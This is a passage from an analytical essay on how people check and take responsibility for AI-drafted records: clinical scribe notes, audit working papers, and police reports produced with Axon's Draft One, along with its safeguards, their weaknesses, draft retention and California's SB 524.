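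Other studies timed the editing, with very different results. In a simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a primary care study, found that revision took 15.2% as long as the consultation, or about a minute and a half for a ten-minute visit. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* found that editing a draft in an orthopaedic office took 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds to document a visit without AI. Most adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so reading a 220-word draft once would take about 55 seconds, leaving no time to make changes.

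The orthopaedic editing times also fell by about a third, from 66 seconds in the morning to 45 in the afternoon, while documentation without AI got only 9% faster. The afternoon patients may have had simpler problems, but the doctors may also have been tired and checked less. Tiredness could shorten editing more than writing because a doctor can sign a finished draft at any speed, but writing a note from scratch takes a minimum amount of time.

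In Singapore, the scribe saved an average of 48 seconds per visit, so a doctor who spent one extra minute checking each draft would be slower than without it. The scribe could still be worth using, because doctors spent about 77% of the visit looking at the patient, up from about 70%, and careful checking afterwards wouldn't undo that. Less typing during the visit may also explain part of the improvement in well-being. Checking becomes much harder to sustain if managers use the expected time saving to schedule more appointments, a risk that TechTarget also reports.

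When time is short, a doctor can start with the parts of the note where serious errors cluster. Fox and colleagues recommend checking allergies and medicines, whether an examination took place, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud, and plans that the note records as already carried out. In one chest-pain consultation they audited, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That entry could stop a patient with a heart attack from getting aspirin. A doctor who had heard the answer in the room would need to read the note to catch the error, but could then correct it in seconds.

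## What does an auditor vouch for when AI drafted the work?

A doctor who signs a note was in the room with the patient, but the partner who signs an audit opinion usually wasn't there when a colleague compared the company's invoices with its delivery notes, and isn't expected to have been. The audit opinion is also a different kind of claim from a medical note. Under *AS 1000*, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the financial statements as a whole are fair in all material respects, while the company's managers remain responsible for the statements. The standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of companies listed in the United States.

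The opinion rests on "reasonable assurance", which the standard defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. An auditor can therefore sign properly and still be wrong, for instance if managers forged documents well enough to fool a careful person. AS 1000 allows a clean opinion only if the auditor followed the PCAOB's standards and obtained enough evidence, so signing without doing that work is improper even if the opinion turns out to be right. This differs from the case of the officer whose unchecked report happens to be true, because part of what the auditor vouches for is having done the work.

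That makes invented work an especially serious error in an AI-drafted working paper. For example, a junior auditor might compare only 22 of 25 sales invoices with signed delivery notes because three notes are missing. The software might then supply the usual wording for a finished test: "We compared 25 sales invoices with signed delivery notes and found no exceptions." Up to four people may sign off before the firm issues its opinion.

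### The chain of sign-offs

The preparer is the person who did the test, in this case the junior. PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the file to demonstrate clearly that the work "was in fact performed", who performed it, and who reviewed it and when. The file must also identify the items inspected, for example by invoice number. The international standard, ISA 230, asks for nearly the same record, and New Zealand's version is XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 230, Audit Documentation* (2026). Neither AS 1215 nor ISA 230 prescribes wording for the sign-off, so the junior's initials and date amount to a claim to have done what the paper describes. The junior is also the only person in the chain who already knows about the missing delivery notes.

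Before AI, audit papers often had too little detail. Goldman, Landes and Mayes report that peer reviewers found many auditors who thought they could document a test just by signing off on the audit programme, the list of planned procedures. One had documented a test of pension plan eligibility this way. AI drafting could easily fix this problem but create another, in which the papers describe in detail a test that nobody finished.

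A more senior reviewer then checks the work. PCAOB's *AS 1201* requires the reviewer to evaluate whether team members performed and documented the work, whether it achieved its objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. The false summary passes the last test, since 25 matching invoices would be good evidence that the sales happened. To find out whether anyone made all 25 comparisons, the reviewer has to open the delivery notes or question the junior. ISA 230 requires the file to record who reviewed what and when, but each working paper doesn't need its own evidence of review. An AI-drafted paper may therefore carry only one person's initials and still comply.

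The engagement partner leads the audit and answers for it. AS 1201 requires the partner to review enough documentation to determine, among other things, that the significant judgements were appropriate and that the evidence supports the opinion. Help from colleagues doesn't reduce this responsibility. The international equivalent, ISA 220, which the Philippines adopted as AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)*, imposes similar duties but adds that the partner "need not review all audit documentation". A partner who never opens the invoice test may therefore be following the rules exactly, whereas an officer who signs a report without reading all of it has fallen short of what readers expect.

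The last person to sign off is the engagement quality reviewer, an experienced auditor from outside the team. PCAOB's *AS 1220* generally bars anyone who led either of the company's two previous audits from this role. The reviewer discusses the significant judgements with the team and reads the documents that bear on them. Approval means that the reviewer, having taken due care, is "not aware of a significant engagement deficiency", which is a weaker claim than saying that none exists. *ISQM 2*, the international standard on these reviews, states that they aren't meant to evaluate whether the entire audit complies with the rules.

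| Sign-off | What it claims | Would this person notice the missing delivery notes? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer | I did this work | Already knows |
| Reviewer | The team did the work, and it supports the conclusion | Only by opening the documents or asking |
| Engagement partner | The evidence as a whole supports the opinion | Probably only if someone raises it or the test is significant |
| Engagement quality reviewer | I know of no significant deficiency | Unlikely |

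Investors see none of these four sign-offs. In the United States, the published report carries the audit firm's signature, and the firm names the partner in a separate filing. Although four people sign, checking this sentence depends almost entirely on the junior. Like a police sergeant reading a plausible report, the later signers have little reason to doubt a statement that somebody finished a routine test.

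### Who prepared a paper that AI wrote?

ISA 220 defines the audit team as the people who carry out the procedures, and it classifies software as a resource they use. An AI tool therefore can't be the preparer. The person who used the tool signs for its output, and the rules on supervising juniors apply to that person. None of the four PCAOB standards mentions AI, including the amended text of AS 1215 that takes effect on December 15, 2026.

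When AI drafts audit work, the file can have one check fewer than it seems to have. A junior who writes a memo about how a company values its stock has to think about the subject, and the reviewer is the second person to do so. If AI writes the memo and the junior pastes it in after a glance, the reviewer is the first. The file shows two names either way. A reviewer who assumes that the junior has worked through the reasoning will probably read less critically than they should.

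Both sets of standards require a file to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the team did, found and concluded. This test works well for the example, which is easier to check than most police narratives because an outsider could use the invoice numbers to repeat the comparison and discover that three delivery notes don't exist.

But suppose all 25 delivery notes exist and match. The outsider would get the same result whether the junior had compared them or the software had only written that someone did. Repeating the test would therefore confirm the result without proving that anyone performed the test before signing.

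Under both AS 1215 and ISA 230, an auditor's oral explanation can clarify the written record but can't support the work on its own. A police officer can at least tell a court about having watched the footage, but an auditor who carefully checked an AI draft and left no record of it will have trouble proving that to an inspector. Initials alone don't show whether the auditor checked the draft carefully, so a useful record would name the source documents and describe any discrepancy.

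The AI's first draft may not be available later, because ISA 230 lets auditors discard superseded drafts, whereas California police agencies must keep them. AS 1215, however, requires auditors to keep information they have identified that contradicts their final conclusions on a significant issue. Suppose an AI drafts a memo stating that the company recorded a large sale a month early. If the auditor investigates and decides that the software was wrong, the record of that work belongs in the file. If the auditor deletes the sentence as a machine's mistake without investigating, it is less clear that the auditor "identified" anything. The safer reading is that the auditor should address a specific warning about a large sale, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

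### What regulators have said about AI

The most detailed official advice comes from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers tools that write text and tools that carry out several steps on their own. In its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. Barbour (2026), in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*, notes that the FRC wasn't responding to identified deficiencies in audit quality, so the guidance isn't evidence that AI has already damaged audits.

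Much of the guidance concerns familiar errors, such as invented content, omissions and faulty reasoning. It also warns that people can misuse correct output. In one example, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises the relevant clauses. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of each contract as a whole and never looks for other obligations that belong in the accounts. Comparing the summary with the lease clauses wouldn't reveal the problem, because the summary is accurate.

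How much a person must check depends on what the audit team does with the output. The FRC illustrates this with two hypothetical tools. The first summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings and cites the passage behind each point. The hypothetical audit firm tests it on companies of different sizes and sectors, but the auditor must still read the minutes. The firm considers building a more complex system that might make that reading unnecessary, but decides that current models may not be consistent enough.

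That is a strong form of review, since the auditor sees everything the summary could have left out. But an auditor who reads the summary first may skim the parts of the minutes it doesn't mention, which is where any omission would be. Reading the minutes first would avoid this, though it would lose some of the focus the tool is meant to provide.

The second tool reads sales contracts and scores each one for the risk that the company has recorded revenue incorrectly. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold, but nobody has to check each score. The team only considers whether the results fit its understanding of the company, and watches during testing for signs that the tool missed something.

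The FRC says a firm may tolerate more errors from a tool if the audit as a whole becomes more reliable than it would be with other methods. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contracts are risky, and a tool selects 60 contracts, including 45 of the risky ones. The team would miss five risky contracts. A random sample of 60 would include only about three risky ones, so the team would miss about 47. Auditors often choose samples by risk rather than at random, so the real advantage would be smaller.

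The partner's signature then depends heavily on tests that the firm ran before the audit began. In the contract example, the audit file records which contracts the tool selected, why it selected them and what the auditors did next. The firm keeps most of its other documentation about the tool centrally. An outsider with only the audit file could follow the work on the 60 selected contracts but would struggle to tell why the tool passed over the other 940.

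The firm also has to keep testing the tool centrally after releasing it. In June 2025, the FRC reported that the UK's largest audit firms weren't formally monitoring how automated tools, including AI, affected the quality of their audits. Without that monitoring, a firm can't know whether a tool that did well in testing still does well on real clients' contracts.

The FRC's website has a good example of an honest label. The web version of the guidance opens with a warning that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that no human verified the result. It directs readers to the PDF for the official text.

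The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). One of them, ISA 220 from 2020, already lists overreliance on automated tools as an obstacle to professional scepticism and names automation bias as a risk. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material* discusses how AI and other automated tools may affect documentation, but it isn't binding.

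The IAASB is now revising three standards on audit evidence and auditors' responses to risk. Accounting Today's *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks* reports that the board prefers general principles to rules for particular technologies and is taking comments until December 15, 2026. IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2026) suggests that the board may also replace the term "automated tools and techniques" and define the new one. General principles will stay relevant longer than rules about today's software, but they leave each firm to decide how closely someone must read an AI-drafted memo.

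### Too much trust and too little

The experiments with doctors mostly showed people trusting AI too much, but auditors can also trust it too little. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections to the estimate when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist.

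This experiment predates today's language models and tested reactions to a disputed number, so it is weak evidence of whether auditors notice errors in a draft. But it suggests that the client could benefit both when an auditor trusts AI too much and accepts a summary that wrongly reports clean test results, and when an auditor trusts it too little and dismisses a correct warning. A firm that only tells its staff to be sceptical of AI could reduce the first mistake and increase the second.

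There is little evidence on how reviewers actually check AI-drafted working papers. The PCAOB's standards and the FRC's guidance describe what reviewers should do but give no figures on how often they catch false statements in these papers. The case for the chain of sign-offs therefore rests mostly on its design, which depends on honest sign-offs.

In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the audit firm BF Borgers had deliberately failed to follow PCAOB standards in hundreds of audits and quarterly reviews. Staff had copied working papers from earlier engagements and changed the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place, and falsely showed that the partner and an engagement quality reviewer had approved the work. The case didn't depend on AI. But inspectors can spot copied papers when they repeat last year's wording, and a language model could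 write a fresh version for every client. Inspectors would then have to rely more on checking the underlying evidence.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

The best-known case of AI errors in an accounting firm's work involved a consultancy project, so no one gave an audit opinion and the chain of sign-offs described above didn't apply. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations.

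After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited research that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI tool, and Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed.

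Even if the recommendations were sound, the references misled readers by implying that someone had consulted works that nobody could have consulted. A false test summary in an audit misleads its reader in the same way, whether or not the accounts are right. Deloitte's false references were much more likely to be discovered, because anyone could read the report and Rudge knew the field well enough to recognise that a reference was false. Audit working papers are confidential, so their later readers are mainly inspectors and other auditors.

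One of those readers may be another AI tool. The FRC gives the example of an auditor who uploads last year's memo as background for a new task. The memo contains outdated facts about the company, so the new draft leaves out important points. If AI had also written last year's memo and an auditor had initialed it without checking it, an invented fact could carry over in the same way.

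## Can software make the signer read the draft?

The main evidence of review in an audit file is initials and dates. Axon's Draft One goes further and can block a report until the officer has done something to the text. Axon's May 2026 user guide describes five safeguards.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | What an officer has done by passing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketed blanks | Always on | Filled in or deleted every blank |
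| Planted errors | Off unless the agency turns them on | Removed some absurd sentences |
| Minimum-change requirement | Optional; the agency can enforce it or only recommend it | If enforced, changed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words |
| Blocked incident types | On for felonies and arrests; the agency can change the list | Entered details that the agency allows |
| Typed-name acknowledgement | Always on, but the agency can rewrite it | Typed a name |

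"Always on" here means that the guide describes no way to turn the safeguard off.

None of the five checks requires the officer to play the recording, so an officer whose role allows drafting but not viewing footage could pass them all. Agencies can also let officers generate drafts from colleagues' recordings. An officer could then sign a first-person account based on footage from someone else's camera.

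### Blanks and squirrels

Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* describes police in Arvada, Colorado, demonstrating Draft One with an intern who pretended to report a stolen car. Each paragraph of the draft ended with a bracketed blank to fill in, such as one for observations of the parking lot.

Axon calls the blanks a proofreading safeguard and a way to reduce made-up details. It instructs the model to leave a blank where a detail is missing, such as a suspect's height. The second justification seems stronger, because a model that couldn't leave a blank might make up a height.

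Clearing the blanks is weak evidence that an officer read the draft. The software blocks submission while any remain, but officers can quickly delete them, as EFF points out. Even an officer who carefully fills in every blank has dealt only with the gaps that the model detected. The Arvada draft had two errors outside the blanks. It changed the surname Martines, which the caller had spelled out, to "Martinez", and a vape pen to a "bank pen". Officer Craig Smith caught both, but he had just spoken to the caller and a reporter was watching.

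Planted errors are meant to show that the officer read the rest of the text. The software adds them after the officer moves the draft from the preview screen into the report, so an officer who reads only the preview won't see them. Axon's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a criminal whose sentence is to walk the plank in a community pool. The officer can't copy or submit the report until all the planted errors are gone.

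This should stop an officer from filing a draft without looking at it, and it takes only seconds. But an officer who skims the draft can spot a squirrel and would still miss the false sentence from the Australian test, about earlier threats to a woman's life, because that sentence fits the incident.

The Federation of American Scientists similarly objects that Axon's planted errors are unlike the ones AI tends to produce, but says this needs testing. It also describes experiments at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected prewritten reports containing invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of these errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. They had no training in editing AI text, and they may be more careful in real cases. But an officer could easily delete a planted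 error about squirrels and still miss a false statement about a knife, which is the kind of error that matters in court.

The blocks can also fail. Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers bypass its guardrails at least three times, according to emails that EFF obtained.

### Changing 40 words out of 400

The minimum-change requirement sets a share of the draft's words that the officer must change. If the agency only recommends the change, an officer who falls short sees a pop-up message but can still submit the report. The software counts changes as follows:

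- Moving words counts.
- Deleting words counts.
- Removing a planted error doesn't count.
- Deleting a bracketed blank doesn't count, but writing new text in its place does.

Leaving out planted errors makes sense, since the software would otherwise give the officer easy changes to make. The other rules make the requirement a poor test of whether anyone checked the facts.

Suppose the software requires an officer to change at least 10% of a 400-word draft, or 40 words. One sentence in the draft is false: "She told me that he had previously made threats against her life." The officer moves a 22-word sentence about parking the patrol car to the start and deletes an 18-word sentence about the weather. If the software counts each moved word once, the officer has changed 40 words, and the report passes with the false sentence still in it.

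A second officer plays the footage, hears the woman say there were no threats, and replaces "previously" with "never". The report is now correct, but the software blocks it until the officer changes 39 more words, because one word is only 0.25% of the draft.

An accurate draft creates the same problem. Detective Jason Lucas told the COPS Office that when Oklahoma City officers compared Draft One's reports with their own, before the department adopted the software, about half the AI reports needed no changes. Under an enforced 10% threshold, an officer who had carefully reviewed one of those reports would still have to alter a tenth of it. Often this would only make the prose slightly worse, but rewording a quotation can change its meaning, and moving a sentence can put events in the wrong order.

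Words typed into blanks count toward the threshold, so an officer who types four words into each of ten blanks also reaches 40 words. The officer had to deal with the blanks anyway, so the requirement adds nothing. Axon advises officers to supply details before generating a draft so that it needs fewer revisions. An officer who follows this advice gets a more complete draft but has a harder time reaching the threshold.

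A department could make better use of the same count by comparing a report with the footage when its count is very low. It would also need to check some heavily edited reports, since it would otherwise miss the first officer in the example.

### Blocked incidents and typed names

Agencies can block AI drafts by charge level, by whether there was an arrest, and by 12 types of incident, including violent crime, domestic disputes and missing persons. This is meant to keep AI out of reports where a mistake could do the most harm. The blocks limit the damage from unread drafts but don't make officers read the drafts that are still allowed.

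The block also relies on what the officer enters. If the software blocks a draft, the officer can change the incident type and try again. Axon's log records both attempts, but a supervisor would have to check it to find out.

Charge level is a rough guide to what is at stake. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, allows Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge. EFF found that many of the resulting reports concerned mental health or domestic disputes. In either kind of report, a false sentence about threats could do serious harm, for example if another officer read it before the next call to the same address.

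The acknowledgement comes last, when the officer types a name under a statement about having reviewed the report. This takes a few seconds and makes it hard for the officer to claim later that they were never told to review it. In Aurora, Colorado, however, officers typically copy the draft into a Word document and edit it there, a police spokesperson told Westword. They therefore sign a statement that they have made any necessary edits before making most of them. They also lose Draft One's side-by-side view of the text and the recording.

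### Why departments turn safeguards off

Government documents showed that police agencies had turned off tools indicating which reports AI wrote, according to Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025). Marketplace interviewed Tekendra Parmar, whose investigation, *Government Documents Show Police Disabling AI Oversight Tools*, appeared in Mother Jones in August 2025. Many departments trying Draft One didn't disclose its use, which could leave both prosecutors and defence lawyers unaware of it.

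In emails that EFF obtained, a Frederick police sergeant told Axon that the department could find its AI-drafted reports while automatic disclosure was on, but not after it turned disclosure off. Frederick did use planted errors, according to Westword, so it kept a safeguard aimed at its own officers but dropped one that informed outside readers.

Disclosure serves a different purpose from planted errors. A footer shows a prosecutor that AI was involved, but it is no evidence that the officer read the draft, and officers can delete it before filing. In a July 2025 statement that appears in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon defended its safeguards, saying that its audit trail records every use of Draft One and that reports carry a disclaimer by default. Both points concern whether AI drafted the report, not whether anyone checked it.

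Planted errors have been unpopular. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that feedback was "not-great" and that most agencies "wouldn't use it". Arvada and Westminster turned the feature off, but Wheat Ridge kept it. Wheat Ridge police told Denver7 that officers know they are accountable for every word in their reports.

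Arvada also says that the final report remains the officer's full responsibility, and Boulder's police spokesperson made the same point to Westword. This makes clear who is to blame for an error but doesn't help anyone find it. Departments may also object that the squirrels are a nuisance to officers who already read their drafts, and a chief might fear that one would end up in a court file. That would be embarrassing, but it would also be useful evidence that nobody had read the report.

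Agencies have also loosened the limits on incident types. Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that prosecutors and agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions", and that most agencies using the software at the time used it for all incidents. Officers in Fort Collins, Colorado, could use it on any case, according to Fortune. Police in Boulder began with minor incidents and extended the tool to everything after prosecutors praised the quality of the reports. Officers then used it for a violent domestic case and a sexual assault. But a prosecutor who hasn't watched the footage is in much the same position as the supervisors in Adams's blinded study, who approved AI-assisted reports as often as others while rating them less accurate.

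### Test images in airport screening

Airport screeners also search for something they almost never find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

Airports try to counter this with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots the fake threat gets a message confirming that it was a test, and one who misses it gets a message too. The system records both results. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and managers learn who needs more training.

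Draft One's planted errors resemble this airport system but leave out its most useful parts. The airport's test images look like real threats, but a planted mention of squirrels looks nothing like a real error, such as a misheard time. The airport software also records misses, so a manager can learn, for example, that a screener overlooks a third of test bombs. Draft One blocks any report that still contains a planted error, so a police chief can learn that filed reports contain none, but not how often officers missed them. Axon's guide lists the events that Draft One logs, and failed attempts to submit a report aren't among them.

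The Federation of American Scientists suggests planting errors of the kind AI really makes and monitoring whether officers correct them. This would be a much better test, because an officer can't tell that "11 p.m." should be "10 p.m." just by reading closely, as a screener can find a test bomb by looking closely at an X-ray. The officer would have to remember the time or go back to the recording, which is the habit the department wants to encourage.

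But planting realistic errors carries a serious risk, because the software has to remove any that the officer misses before the report is filed. If it fails, the police will have deliberately put a believable falsehood into a criminal case. The bug in Axon's guardrails shows that such a failure is plausible. Departments could avoid the risk by testing officers on closed cases, with the footage available, and recording which errors they miss. Officers would know it was a test and might try harder than usual, so the results would be a better measure of how well they can check a draft than of how well they usually do.

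### Making people think first

Researchers have also tested designs that interrupt people before they accept an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by replacing an ingredient. A simulated AI gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or click to reveal it.

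These designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefits were larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the officers most inclined to skim might gain the least.

Choosing an ingredient is much simpler than checking a page of text, and the participants had no recording to consult. The result about ratings probably carries over best. If people dislike the checks that work, companies that sell to police departments have a reason to make those checks optional, and departments have a reason to turn them off.

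In police work, deciding first means that officers give their own account before they see the draft. Stanley argues for this partly because it would make it harder to justify an illegal search afterwards with a remark that only the camera picked up.

As an alternative to Draft One, Stanley suggests that officers dictate their reports to software that transcribes and lightly tidies them, with the audio preserved. Draft One now comes close because agencies can let officers generate a narrative from dictation alone, but Axon would need to start keeping the audio.

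At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, an officer could give a short account of the main events in a minute or two. But a short account leaves things out, and a defence lawyer may treat every later addition as suspicious. Departments would have to state clearly that the first account records what came to mind and may be incomplete.

### Linking the draft to the recording

Draft One shows the recording and its transcript beside the text, but the officer has to find the passage behind each sentence. Software could link each sentence to the moment in the recording it came from. Abridge, which makes one of the ambient scribes in the emergency-room studies, offers clinicians a similar feature called Linked Evidence.

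With such a link, the officer in the Australian case could have clicked on the sentence about earlier threats and heard the woman deny them. If a draft contains eight important names, times, quotations or accusations, and each takes 15 seconds to check, checking them all takes two minutes. Searching an hour of footage for them could take much longer.

The software could also record which clips the officer played. This would be better evidence of review than a count of changed words, because it would also credit officers who checked the draft and found it accurate. Officers could still play clips without listening, and some probably would if their department required a certain number of clicks.

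Links don't help much with omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to click on. The software could highlight parts of the transcript that the draft didn't use, but the officer would still have to remember details that nobody mentioned aloud, such as a bruise or a nod.

Another option is to flag passages that are likely to be wrong. Draft One does this crudely by labelling recordings with poor sound "File not recommended". A finer version could underline words that the speech-recognition software transcribed with low confidence, which might have caught "bank pen". But a clearly recorded line from a film would get no flag, and neither would a wrong inference from an accurate transcript. Officers might also assume that an unflagged sentence is correct. Flags would therefore work best as a guide to what to check first, and a trial should measure whether officers miss more errors in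 the unflagged text.

Westword quotes a related complaint from the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, that Draft One alone determined which parts of the audio were unintelligible and didn't track its error rate or how many errors officers fixed. The office also warned that some errors were so small that reviewers would miss them.

### Random audits

A department can also check finished reports against the recordings. After a year-long pilot, Boulder's police chief told the COPS Office that a first-line supervisor would compare reports with the footage every month. The chief wanted residents to know that somebody was checking regularly. The Federation of American Scientists says Boulder "tried" these audits, but nobody seems to have published the number of errors found.

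Audits measure whether signed reports are true, which is what everyone else in the system cares about. They would catch an officer who removes every planted error and changes 40 words but never checks a fact. They can also find omissions if the auditor watches the footage before reading the report.

Suppose a department files 1,000 AI-drafted reports a month and audits a random 2% of them, at an hour each. That takes 20 hours, or 1.2 minutes for each report filed. An officer who files 20 reports a month has about a one-in-three chance of being audited each month, and a 99% chance of at least one audit in a year. Officers would know that careless work was likely to be discovered eventually, although a single audited report would be weak evidence of an officer's usual accuracy.

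The main weakness is that 98% of reports would go unaudited, and a defendant might plead guilty before an auditor finds an error in the report. Audits can improve officers' habits and help the department decide whether to keep the software, but they can't protect everyone named in a report. For serious cases, a department could audit every AI-drafted report before sending it to prosecutors.

### What checking costs

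Axon promises on its product page that the workflow saves "significant time while still ensuring that each report is reviewed". Most of its safeguards take little time, largely because the officer can complete them without opening the recording. Removing squirrels takes seconds, and changing 40 words might take a minute or two. Blocking incident types, however, gives up the entire time saving on every blocked report.

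The alternatives above would add a little over four minutes per report: one minute for a spoken account, two for checking eight linked claims and 1.2 for audits. These are rough estimates, and nobody has tested the combination. If Axon is right that officers save an average of 23 minutes, a department could do all of this and keep about 80% of the saving. If the Manchester trial is a better guide, there is no clear saving, and the extra steps could make AI drafting slower than writing by hand. Links might recover some of that time for officers who already search through footage to check their drafts.

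Replaying the whole recording is harder to justify. The staged call in Arvada lasted seven and a half minutes, so a full replay would use about a third of the 23 minutes. For an incident as long as Sergeant Gilmore's search in Oklahoma City, officers would usually do better to write the report themselves and use the footage to check details they are unsure about.

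## Can anyone tell afterwards who wrote what?

A defence lawyer who reads an AI-drafted police report a year later sees one continuous first-person account. Nothing in the wording separates the officer's sentences from the software's. The lawyer can tell them apart only if somebody kept the report's provenance, the recorded history of how it came to be. A full history of an AI-drafted record would include:

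- the source recording, and any notes the signer gave the software
- the transcript
- the model and its version
- the first draft, exactly as the model produced it
- every later change, and who made it
- the final text
- the attestation, in the words the person signed
- the time of each step

Vendors keep replacing their models, so an expert who wants to test whether the software tends to make a particular mistake needs the version that drafted the report.

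First drafts would also help researchers look for slanted reporting. Axon sells Tasers as well as Draft One, and Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that such companies have an interest in how reports describe their own products. They could train their AI to leave a product out or make it look good. Stanley doesn't show that any company has done this. A researcher could test for it by comparing recordings with first drafts from a few hundred Taser incidents. The filed reports alone wouldn't be enough, because any slant might have come from the officer.

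### Comparing the first draft with the filed report

In this invented example, an officer investigates a theft from a shop. The left column shows the software's first draft, and the right column shows the report the officer filed.

| First draft | Filed report |
|---|---|
| The clerk told me that the man took a bottle of whisky. | The clerk told me that the man took a bottle of vodka. |
| The man told me that he had paid for it. | *(no such sentence)* |
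| The man appeared nervous. | The man appeared nervous. |
| *(no such sentence)* | He had a fresh cut on his left hand. |

Somebody changed "whisky" to "vodka", but only the recording can show which word the clerk used. The mention of the cut hand almost certainly came from a person, since the software works from audio.

The deleted sentence, which reported the man saying he had paid, would interest the defence most. Whoever deleted it either removed a statement in his favour or corrected the software's mistake of attributing another customer's words to him. A lawyer who watched all the footage might find the remark anyway, but the first draft shows where to look.

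The unchanged sentence is the hardest to interpret. The software may have inferred nervousness from the man's words, or the officer may have mentioned it aloud or typed it in a note. The two columns would look the same in each case, whether the officer then checked the sentence against the video or never read it.

### Why Axon didn't keep the drafts

Until late 2025, this comparison was impossible with Draft One unless an officer had saved a copy of the draft. In its July 2025 investigation, EFF quoted an Axon product manager who had told a roundtable that the company didn't store original drafts "by design" because it didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type.

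EFF replied that a report typed in a word processor has one author, while Draft One's text passes from Axon to the officer. It therefore wanted agencies to treat the AI draft and the officer's version as separate records. EFF seems right about the AI draft, though the word-processor comparison does fit the officer's later edits.

The worry about extra copies deserves more sympathy than EFF gave it. A first draft might wrongly describe a named person as a drug user, and keeping the draft preserves that accusation after the officer has deleted it. The "disclosure headaches" are a weaker reason to discard drafts, because they consist largely of defence lawyers learning where the software went wrong. Drafts also need little storage. At about 3 kilobytes per 500-word draft, 100,000 of them would take up about 300 megabytes, less than a typical hour of body-camera video. The main burden is the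 staff time needed to find drafts, review them and hand them over.

EFF also found that some agencies couldn't tell which of their reports AI had drafted. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF in response to a records request that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months. Its officers had to end each narrative with a disclosure naming Draft One, so a records manager could search for those words.

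When police in Frederick, Colorado, needed a similar list, an Axon representative told them to go through each user's audit trail. Axon then exported the data itself, because EFF learned that the company tracked these reports internally. The representative had written that Axon hadn't expected to need to make such searches easy. That sounds more like neglect than a plan to avoid scrutiny, though the missing drafts were a deliberate choice.

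The audit trails contained little. One from Bishop, California, shows that an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement on February 6, 2025, but it contains none of the text.

### What Draft One keeps now

Axon has since fixed some of this. Its May 2026 guide describes a usage report covering every user in an agency, so administrators no longer have to search officer by officer. The guide also describes a feature for keeping original drafts, which Axon scheduled for December 2025 in response to new legislation. That passage still describes the release as upcoming, but another part of the guide lists the retained drafts among the reports an agency can run.

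Retention is off by default because, according to Axon, agencies should update their policies and retention schedules before the software starts storing drafts. Once an administrator turns it on, the software saves the text the officer sees in the preview, before any edits. It doesn't save edited versions or planted errors.

Draft One doesn't keep the officer's own notes, so someone who treats the whole saved draft as the machine's work can be misled. If the officer in the example had typed "he seemed nervous", that observation would look like the software's invention. An officer can also lengthen or shorten a draft, add details, or discard it and start again, and the guide doesn't specify which version then counts as the original.

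Agencies can lose drafts even with retention on. One setting deletes a draft when the agency deletes the footage it is based on, and Axon warns agencies not to use this setting if they must keep reports longer than footage. Redacting a narrative in Axon's records software as part of a partial sealing also deletes the whole original draft, so staff have to download a copy first to keep it. The audit trail records downloads and deletions.

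As of May 2026, Axon offered the feature only in the United States, so the Royal Canadian Mounted Police couldn't use it in its pilot.

### What California requires

SB 524 made the first draft a legal record in California from January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 524*, a copy of the enacted text in an archive of AI laws, sets out these duties for police agencies:

- **Disclosure.** The report must name every AI program used and state that AI wrote it fully or in part. This can appear on each page or in the body of the text.
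- **Signature.** The officer must sign to verify the contents, in the wording discussed earlier.
- **First draft.** The agency must keep it for as long as it keeps the official report.
- **Audit trail.** The agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on, for the same period.

As noted earlier, the draft doesn't count as the officer's statement.

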